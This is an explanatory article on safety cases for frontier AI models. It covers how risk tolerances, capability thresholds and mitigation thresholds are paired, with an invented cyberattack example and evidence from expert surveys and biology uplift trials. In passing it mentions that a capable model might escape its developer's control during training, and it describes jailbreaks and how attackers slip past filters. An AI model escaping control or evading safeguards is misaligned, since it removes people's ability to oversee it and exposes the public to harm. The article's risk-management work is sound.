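# Safety cases for frontier AI models: pairing risk indicators with mitigation thresholds before training begins

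## What are safety cases, capability thresholds and risk indicators?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and air traffic services have written safety cases for decades, often because the law requires them. In the mid-2020s, researchers, governments and a few AI companies began to apply the idea to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as the language models behind commercial chatbots. They worry that a model might contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or helping criminals break into a power grid.

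The risk a model poses depends largely on what it can do and how well the protections around it work. Developers can measure both, at least roughly, and many of the largest have published policies that require protections of a certain strength once tests show a certain level of dangerous capability. The levels in such a policy are thresholds, and the measurements developers compare with them are indicators. In a safety case, the developer argues that the thresholds are sound and that a particular model, used in a particular way, meets them.

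### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", ideally with a number. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that, if true, together imply that the developer has met it. The evidence supports those claims and can range from test results to expert surveys. The scope is the range of conditions under which the safety case holds.

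Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to anyone with a free account, and worries that criminals will use it to carry out a cyberattack. Its objective might be to keep the chance of an attack that does $500 million of damage below 1% per year, an illustrative figure from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Its argument could be that an attack on that scale requires finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software, and that neither the criminals most likely to rely on a chatbot nor the chatbot itself can do this, so access to it barely changes the odds. As evidence, the company would attach the chatbot's scores on hacking tasks, a report from outside specialists who tried to get working attack code out of it, and a survey of security experts on which step of an attack is the hardest. The scope would specify the version of the model, how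 users reach it, and when the case expires. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software and for a set amount of further training, after which the developer must prepare a new one.

The company in this example uses an inability argument, claiming that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm even without safeguards. If a later version could find such flaws, the company would need a safeguards argument, claiming that the model is safe despite its capabilities because safeguards keep the remaining risk low enough. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use inability arguments and these arguments to stop working as models improved.

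A test report on the same chatbot would contain the hacking scores and little else. If the chatbot solved 20% of the tasks, a reader couldn't tell whether that was reassuring, because the report wouldn't connect the score to what a criminal could do with the chatbot. In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this connection a warrant, the reason a piece of data supports a claim. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the diagrams that safety engineers use today back to Toulmin's scheme.

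A checklist has a different gap, because it covers only what the company did and not the result. The company could tick off outside testing, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and round-the-clock monitoring, and still release something dangerous. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until they see a convincing argument that it is safe.

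### Origins in other industries

In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required every seam to have at least two outlets. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) contrasts that law with the British regulations introduced in 1984, after the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the release of toxic chemicals at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. The 1984 regulations required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to submit a safety case showing that they had identified the major hazards and had adequate controls. The regulations did not list the parts a plant must have. Cullen reasoned that major accidents tend to happen when several factors coincide and that "history is unlikely to repeat itself exactly", so a rule written after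 one disaster may do little to prevent the next.

The nuclear industry had reached this point earlier. Hawkins counts the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 among the disasters that gave rise to safety cases. Wilkinson (2002) recounts in *Safety Cases* that under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965, every nuclear plant needs a licence before it can operate. One standard condition of that licence is an adequate safety case. Offshore oil followed later, after fire and explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and recommended making it unlawful to run a platform until the regulator had accepted the operator's safety case for it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, introduced regulations to that effect on 31 May 1993. An operator that departs from the procedures in its own accepted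 case can be prosecuted, an arrangement Cullen described as "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions".

Wilkinson, then an official in Australia's offshore safety programme, thought the main benefit of a safety case came from preparing it. While writing theirs, the operators of one 1970s platform noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on changes. Most of the evidence for safety cases is anecdotal, like this example. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, though practitioners mostly believe they work.

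In civil aviation, EUROCONTROL's *FRA Safety case approach* distinguishes a safety case for a continuing air traffic service from one for a change to that service. The distinction applies easily to AI products, which developers change every few months.

The best-known failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Haddon-Cave examined in an official review. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the Ministry of Defence had outsourced the work to the original manufacturers, that hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew the document existed, and that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly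 mitigated. He called the result "paper safety" and proposed replacing the term "safety case" with "risk case", so that the people writing them would stop assuming from the outset that the system was safe.

Hawkins sees the same faults in safety cases across industries. Writers look for evidence that favours the answer they want, and treat the case as paperwork. They also write it after the engineers have finished, when it can no longer influence the design and everyone is under pressure to approve what already exists. For AI, this last fault raises the question of how much of the argument a developer should settle before it has built the model.

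### Tolerance, thresholds and indicators

Discussions of AI risk often use "threshold" to mean several different things. The most basic is better called a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk a developer must not exceed. It is best stated as the probability of a given harm per year. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. This limit concerns harm and would be the same for any aircraft design. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the equivalent for AI through a democratic process. As of early 2025, they knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set such a tolerance.

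Nobody can directly observe a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so developers need signals they can measure. A risk indicator is a signal that stands in for risk, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capability. Some risk indicators lie outside the model, such as a rise in criminals' use of AI. A control indicator is a signal of how well the mitigations work. Examples include the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks and the number of conversations per month in which users "jailbreak" the model, meaning they get past its refusals with cleverly worded prompts. The risk management literature calls these key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs).

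Campos and colleagues offer a fictional example of how the terms fit together, built on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks for AI models.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The level of risk that the developer must not exceed | Less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage |
| Risk indicator | A measurable signal that stands in for risk | The model's score on Cybench |
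| Capability threshold | The value of a capability-based risk indicator at which stronger mitigations become necessary | 60% |
| Control indicator | A measurable signal of how well mitigations work | The level of security against theft of the model |
| Mitigation threshold | The value that the control indicator must reach once the model crosses the capability threshold | Level 3 |

The tolerance applies to residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has applied its mitigations, so a model that crosses the capability threshold is not necessarily too dangerous to use. In the example, a model that scores 70% is still within the tolerance if the company's security is at level 3. A model that scores 55% could exceed the tolerance if the experts who chose 60% underestimated how much a weaker model would help a criminal.

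The mitigation threshold specifies how much protection the developer needs, but not which measures will provide it. A pairing is the rule that links a capability threshold to a mitigation threshold under a given tolerance. In principle, a developer who has set any two of these three values can derive the third using a risk model, which is a step-by-step account, with probabilities, of how the capability could lead to harm.

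Real capability thresholds are usually less precise than 60% on a named test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), by the evaluation organisation METR, compiles many of them, and most are descriptions in words. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is the point at which a model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No single test measures that, so developers run easier and cheaper tests and keep a safety margin, strengthening protections when the results suggest that the threshold is close.

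### The stages of a model's life

An AI model can pose risks long before it is deployed, whereas an aircraft endangers few people until it flies. The timing of mitigations therefore depends on the stages a model goes through.

During planning, the developer decides how much computing power to use and runs small experiments. During training, the model first learns from an enormous body of text and other data, and the developer then adjusts its behaviour with further training, called fine-tuning. Training produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of them can run the model and undo its training to refuse harmful requests, so protection against theft matters as soon as the weights are worth stealing. Campos and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable model might escape its developer's control during training.

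Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Evaluators measure dangerous capabilities, and red teams attack the system to find ways around the safeguards. The results depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out everything the model can do, since a model that fails a task under one prompt may succeed under another or with better tools.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model, often before the public can. The developer may then release the model through a website or a programming interface, where it can watch for abuse and withdraw the service, or publish the weights, which it cannot take back. In the last stage, upgrades such as new tools, better prompting or a little more fine-tuning can make a released model more capable without a new training run, and so carry it over a threshold it had not reached in testing.

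Developers set different requirements for development and deployment. Under the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards against misuse before deployment, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer sketch the safety case during development, complete it before deployment, and revise it when something changes, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak.

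### How the ideas came together

Capability thresholds and safety cases entered AI policy separately. In 2023, METR introduced the idea of a company policy built on capability thresholds, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These policies are now generally called frontier safety frameworks.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul the same month. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not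 keep its risks below their thresholds. The full text, available in the AGORA policy database as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), calls for companies to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

The text let signatories define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place, so one company's "threshold" might be a capability threshold and another's a risk tolerance. This partly explains why the vocabulary became so confusing. At the same summit, twenty-seven countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which included capability thresholds.

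Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop these ideas in 2023, gave them a general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain mitigations will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. Karnofsky called the triggering capability a tripwire. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous capabilities within a year or two and people who doubted that they would ever arrive could accept the same promise. Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind's first framework listed capability levels and possible mitigations but did not specify which mitigations went with which level, as an if-then commitment would.

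Safety cases came to AI mainly from safety engineering. In 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), began a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that then existed. AISI considered capability tests sufficient for the models of the time, which it believed could not cause an irreversible loss of human control. It thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more capable models, because how to control them was still an open research problem. Sketches would at least show what evidence was missing. Two companies' frameworks already provided for safety cases. Anthropic planned "affirmative cases" for its higher capability levels, and Google DeepMind listed a safety case among its stronger mitigations.

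Buhl and colleagues connected safety cases to safety frameworks in October 2024. They pointed out that a safety framework is a policy for a whole company, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer can base the case on its framework, but it must both prove that it followed its own rules and justify them, by explaining why a model below the capability thresholds, or above them with the promised mitigations, poses no unacceptable risk.

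## How is a risk indicator paired with a required level of mitigation?

A developer that defends its thresholds in a safety case has to explain why a given level of mitigation is enough for a given level of capability. Campos and colleagues start with the amount of risk society will accept and work backwards to pair a risk indicator with a required level of mitigation. They adapted this method from nuclear power and aviation.

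### From a tolerance to a rule

The developer starts by setting a risk tolerance, ideally with numbers for both the probability and the amount of damage. Some harms are hard to quantify, and for those Campos and colleagues accept a probability limit on a described scenario, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The tolerance should also specify whether it covers all harm of a given type or only the harm that AI adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives an example of a limit on added harm, in which AI must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

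The developer then builds a risk model. Nuclear and aviation engineers use event trees, which follow a mishap forward through its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the failures that could have caused it. An AI developer splits each scenario into steps small enough to measure, such as a criminal group's search for a flaw in a company's software. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones worked. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate an attack's chance of success this way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. When there are alternative routes in, such as tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw, they calculate the chance of getting in as one minus the chance that every route fails.

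The developer then needs a test whose score tracks one or more of these steps. Campos and colleagues suggest finding it with a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers, and revise their estimates over several rounds. The survey might ask which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by 10 percentage points. Scores on tasks chosen this way have a known real-world meaning, unlike scores on most benchmarks.

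The threshold on that test has to be precise. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. Not every published policy is that precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 22% for its risk indicators, in part because the company listed types of benchmark without naming the benchmarks or the scores that would count as dangerous.

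To derive the mitigation threshold, the developer runs the risk model again with protections in place and looks for the weakest level of protection that keeps residual risk within the tolerance. The developer can then use any combination of filters, identity checks and monitoring that reaches that level.

A developer that can't reach the required level of mitigation must pause development until it can. Some levels may be out of reach for years. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defined five levels of security for model weights and judged that nobody could yet achieve the fifth, which is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A pairing that required level 5 would have stopped development at the time.

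### Containment, deployment and assurance

Campos and colleagues want control indicators for three types of mitigation, one of which is containment. Containment indicators measure how well the developer controls access to the model. Where no continuous measure exists, Campos and colleagues would use RAND's security levels and have outsiders audit the result. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal hacking syndicates and its own disgruntled employees. To reach that level, it must keep the weights on dedicated devices, run a programme against insider threats and maintain two independent layers of security, among many other requirements.

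Deployment indicators measure how well the developer prevents harm from the model's use, including misuse by people with legitimate access. Before release, a developer can't yet count jailbreaks per month, so it can use the model's score on a jailbreak benchmark instead.

Once a model is capable enough to do serious damage by itself, capability tests can no longer show that it is safe, so the developer needs assurance indicators, which provide positive evidence that it won't cause harm. One possible indicator is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given accuracy. Assurance is the least developed part of Campos and colleagues' method. As of early 2025, they knew of no process that could provide strong assurance for a large language model, so they ask developers for a credible plan to create one, with its assumptions spelled out.

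Campos and colleagues give only one complete pairing, a fictional example that requires level 3 security when a model scores 60% on Cybench. They did not base its numbers on a survey or calculation, and they add that such links are still difficult to establish with current methods.

The example also leaves out a large part of the risk. Level 3 security would hinder a gang that tried to steal the weights, but would do nothing about a customer who jailbreaks the model through the company's website. A complete rule for the same harm would also need a deployment threshold.

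### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that criminals use a chatbot in 20 attacks per year, that each successful attack would do $500 million of damage, and that no attack could succeed without the chatbot. In each attack, the criminals must break into a company's network (a 20% chance), spread through it (10%) and destroy the backups before anyone notices (10%). Multiplying these gives each attack a 0.2% chance of success. With 20 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds each year is about 4%.

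If the tolerance is 1% per year, only a quarter of that risk is acceptable. The safeguards must therefore block 75% of the attacks, so that no more than five per year get past them. In general:

*Share of attacks to block = 1 − tolerance ÷ (attacks per year × chance that each succeeds)*

The company still has to connect the 0.2% to something it can test. Suppose experts judge that the criminals would have this chance with help from a model that solves half the tasks in a certain hacking test. The company would then pair that score with a requirement that the model's safeguards block at least 75% of attacks.

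The formula links three quantities, so fixing any two of them determines the third:

- **Tolerance and capability threshold fixed:** with a 1% tolerance and a 0.2% chance of success, the safeguards must block 75% of attacks.
- **Tolerance and mitigation threshold fixed:** if the best safeguards available block 90% of attacks, two per year get through, and the company can stay within 1% as long as each has no more than a 0.5% chance of success. The test score that corresponds to 0.5% is the highest capability threshold it can afford.
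- **Capability and mitigation thresholds fixed:** if the chance of success is 0.2% and the safeguards block half the attacks, the company has accepted a 2% risk per year, whether or not it ever wrote that number down.

Campos and colleagues believe that developers who don't state a risk tolerance still imply one through their choice of mitigations, but outsiders can't easily work out what it is. They also point out that few mitigations exist for the most serious risks, so a developer often has to limit the model's capabilities to what its existing protections can handle.

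The table shows how the requirement changes with the chance of success, for the same 20 attacks and 1% tolerance.

| Chance that each attack succeeds | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of attacks to block | Attacks per year that may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 1% | 0% | 20 |
| 0.1% | about 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 0.2% | about 4% | 75% | 5 |
| 0.4% | about 8% | 87.5% | 2.5 |

In the top row, the company needs no safeguards and could base its safety case on an inability argument. In the rows below, it needs a safeguards argument, which must get stronger with each row.

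Real criminals would have some chance of succeeding without the chatbot, so it matters whether the tolerance limits total risk or added risk. Suppose they could succeed 0.05% of the time unaided. The yearly risk would then be 1% even without the chatbot. A 1% limit on total risk would require the company to block every attempt to use the chatbot in an attack. If the limit were instead one percentage point of added risk, blocking about 67% of those attempts would be enough.

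Anterola and colleagues do a similar calculation in dollars. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, subtract the damage that would have occurred without AI, and scale the result by how widely the developer offers the model. Using placeholder inputs they chose themselves, they find that effective access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what an openly available service allows to keep added damage under $1 billion per year, and to about 0.74% to keep it under $500 million. They offer these figures as targets for auditors to check and do not claim that any existing access scheme meets them. Better inputs would have to come from incident records and expert surveys, for which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure.

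Expected damage in dollars is different from the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A thousand thefts of $1 million do the same dollar damage as a single $1 billion blackout, but a tolerance meant to prevent catastrophes applies only to the blackout.

### Safety margins

Now suppose the evaluators stopped too early, and with more time they would have found that the model helps criminals break in 40% of the time instead of 20%. The chance that an attack succeeds is then 0.4%, the yearly risk without safeguards is about 8%, and the safeguards must block 87.5% of attacks. If the company keeps to its original 75%, it runs a risk of about 2% per year, twice its tolerance, even though its indicators show that it is following its own rule.

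The step from 75% to 87.5% halves the number of attacks allowed to get through. Every further doubling of the model's usefulness to criminals halves that number again.

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a measured capability and the true danger point, to allow for errors like this one and for later gains. In the example, the company could require 87.5% blocking at the score where 75% would be enough by its best estimate. Or it could keep the requirement at 75% and apply it earlier, at the score that corresponds to a 0.1% chance of success. Either way, if the true chance were double the estimate at that score, the risk would still be no more than about 1%.

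The margin should depend on how wrong the measurements could be, and in hacking tests they can be very wrong. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with the security firm Irregular in which testers gave models much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models released around November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and AISI estimated that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. An attempt at the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so many criminals could afford it. If a sixfold error applied in full to the worked example, the safeguards would have to block about 96% of attacks. However, a test score rarely translates so directly into success against real companies, and AISI did not know whether the pattern holds outside hacking.

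Developers also need time to prepare protections before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the common practice of setting a buffer in months or in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The developer picks a test result that would mean the model is still that far short of the threshold, and starts preparing protections when a model reaches that result. If progress speeds up, a buffer set in months gives less time than planned.

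Measurements of the safeguards can be wrong too. If the company believes its safeguards block 75% of attacks but they block only 50%, twice as many attacks get through as it thinks. Combined with the twofold error about the model, this makes the true risk four times the estimate, so a margin that covers only one of the errors is too small. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, asks for a margin that accounts for both errors, as well as capability gains after the assessment and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The developer chooses the size of the margin and must justify it.

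### Where the calculation can fail

The worked example has one risk and one tolerance, but a real model poses several risks. Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among capabilities. A company that wants its model to be good at programming might allot more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other risks. If cyberattacks received 0.4 percentage points of a 1% budget, the safeguards in the example would have to block 90% of attacks instead of 75%.

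If a company doesn't divide its total risk limit among the individual risks, it can meet every threshold and still exceed the total. With four independent risks, each held to 1% per year, the chance that at least one of the harms occurs is nearly 4%. For this reason, the European Commission's chapter requires companies to judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. Risks are hard to add up because there is no agreed way to convert deaths into dollars, and because a single theft of the model's weights could raise all the risks at once. One company's limit also doesn't account for the risks its competitors create. If five companies each stayed within 1%, they could together expose the public to a risk of almost 5%.

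Adding more safeguards may help less than expected if they share weaknesses. Suppose the company runs two filters that each block 75% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 16 gets past both, so the company blocks almost 94%. If the same jailbreaks defeat both, the company still blocks only 75%.

Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded that many would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis was theoretical and did not cover the filters and monitoring that companies use against criminals, but it is still a good reason not to multiply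 failure rates without evidence of independence. It is safer to attack all the safeguards at once and measure what gets through. This approach also suits a control indicator that Campos and colleagues intended to summarise the safeguards' combined effect.

Even a careful measurement of this sort covers only the attacks the testers tried. Attackers who fail can try again, and they learn from what works. If a blocked attacker could rephrase the request, with a fresh 25% chance of success each time, about three-quarters of attackers would get past the filter within five tries. Attackers also look for the weakest route. RAND warns that extra spending on one type of defence, such as protection against malicious code, doesn't make up for gaps in another, such as physical access to the machines. A company could score well on every defence it measured and still lose the weights through a forgotten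 copy on a less secure server.

The number of attacks can also change. More criminals might attempt extortion if they hear that a chatbot is useful for it. Forty attacks per year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, require the same 87.5% blocking as 20 attacks with a 0.4% chance. Tests of the model would not detect an increase in attacks, so the developer also has to monitor risk indicators outside the model.

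Finally, an indicator can lose its connection to the harm it stands for, as Cybench did within about a year of appearing in the fictional pairing. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it was given, in all ten trials. Anthropic considered the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the capabilities of frontier models. Such a model would still trigger a 60% threshold, but once every strong model scores near 100%, the benchmark can't show when a company should move from level 3 security to level 4.

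Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench for this reason. They wanted an indicator that left room for higher scores, had results replicated by independent groups, and bore directly on the risk. Their first choice was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, although it still lacked independent replication. No model had completed it before 2026. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

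Another of their candidates, CyberGym, already looked out of date. It tests whether models can reproduce known flaws in real software, and they listed a top success rate of about 20%. Anthropic had reported 83% on the same 1,507 tasks three months earlier, though perhaps with a different set-up. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a broader shift from staged puzzles towards realistic environments.

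Realistic tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The simulated networks that Mythos Preview broke into had no active defenders and little security monitoring, so its success probably overstates what it could do to a well-run company. A score can also become less alarming over time if defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them.

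Campos and colleagues suggest that, after release, developers add indicators closer to the harm, such as real incidents found in the model's usage logs. In the worked example, a company that expected five attacks per year to get past its safeguards and found fifteen would know that its pairing was wrong. Waiting for a successful attack would teach it much less, because ten years without one would be likely whether the yearly risk were 1% (a 90% chance) or 4% (a 66% chance).

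## What evidence sets the thresholds?

To pair a capability with a mitigation, a developer needs to know how many people would attempt an attack, how much a model would help them, and how much safeguards would reduce that help. Before 2025, researchers had published very few such numbers. They have since gathered some by asking experts, and others by running trials that compare people working with a model to people working without one.

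### From test scores to probabilities

Campos and colleagues suggested asking experts what a score on a hacking test means for a real attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for one step of an attack, in which a criminal group writes malware and gets it to work on an S&P 500 company's systems. Forecasters had already estimated that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The experts estimated how that figure would change if the group had a model that could solve Cybench tasks up to a certain difficulty. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest.

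Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded responses from two who had misread the question. The experts had 15 minutes to read about each task, discuss it and revise their estimates. They thought that the best models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

Much of the spread came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought the same model would help only a little, because Cybench tasks are isolated puzzles and real malware development involves many connected problems. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more such puzzles wouldn't resolve the disagreement, and that researchers should measure the steps of an attack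 more directly. They also noted that the experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and that some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each task.

A safety margin could cover a disagreement of this size. If a 40% chance at this step led to the 75% blocking requirement in the earlier worked example, a 65% chance would raise the requirement to about 85%. But the estimates apply to only one step and assume the criminals have already got past the model's safeguards. Models have also since reached the highest skill level included, so a developer can't use the estimates to judge what a stronger model would add.

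SaferAI, the non-profit behind that study, then led a more ambitious one, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It modelled nine complete types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each type, it estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It linked these estimates to scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a test based on flaws in real software.

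The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made about 50 estimates, twice, for ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, which was only one of the nine attack types. For the other eight, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

With the best AI available in late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. It rose further with an AI that could solve all the test tasks. The ransomware model allowed a comparison between the human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the two groups' estimates of the increase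 in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

An error of that size would be too large for most safety margins. In the worked example, if the risk were ten times the estimate, the safeguards would have to block 97.5% of attacks instead of 75%. The human estimates also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Better data would be hard to get, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and companies often hide their losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree.

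The nine models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so they help with the capability side of a pairing but do not quantify the effect of safeguards.

### An almost complete pairing for biology

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, came closer to covering both risk and safeguards. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

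| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Relative to the baseline, the last two rows show that the safeguards remove about 89% of the risk that AI adds, leaving 0.1 percentage points of added risk per year. If a regulator had set its tolerance at that level, the figures would provide a capability threshold, a risk tolerance and a set of mitigations that keeps risk within it.

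A developer would still struggle to use the troubleshooting test and the estimate with safeguards as a rule. The test is easy to score, but the estimate belongs to a different scenario, about what non-experts could make. Half of the protection comes from governments requiring DNA synthesis companies to check their customers and orders, which an AI developer can't impose by itself. The other half is keeping model weights private and preventing jailbreaks, with no stated standard for the jailbreak defences.

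The experts were also wrong about timing. Most expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. On their estimates, the risk for 2028 should be about five times the baseline. But people who misjudged how hard the test was for a model might also have misjudged what passing it means for the risk. The forecasts alone can't show whether they did, because large epidemics of this kind are too rare to check them against.

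### Trials of human uplift

Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do without it. Trials can measure it directly, at least for the parts of an attack that researchers can safely reproduce. In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues still judged research on AI and biological risk to be at an early stage and often speculative (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*).

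The largest laboratory trial so far took place the following summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use the best available models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous requests.

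Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help. Other results suggested that models may have helped. A larger share of the people with models completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

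Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial of this size would therefore probably miss an increase large enough to halve the number of attacks the safeguards in the worked example can let through.

A lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach, may not fully explain why the novices failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then assemble them by hand. The original records suggested that 56 people with models had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them had then succeeded. Laboratory notebooks showed that just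 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A threshold based on the 2025 result could therefore be too high for newer models.

Models helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than novices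 using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

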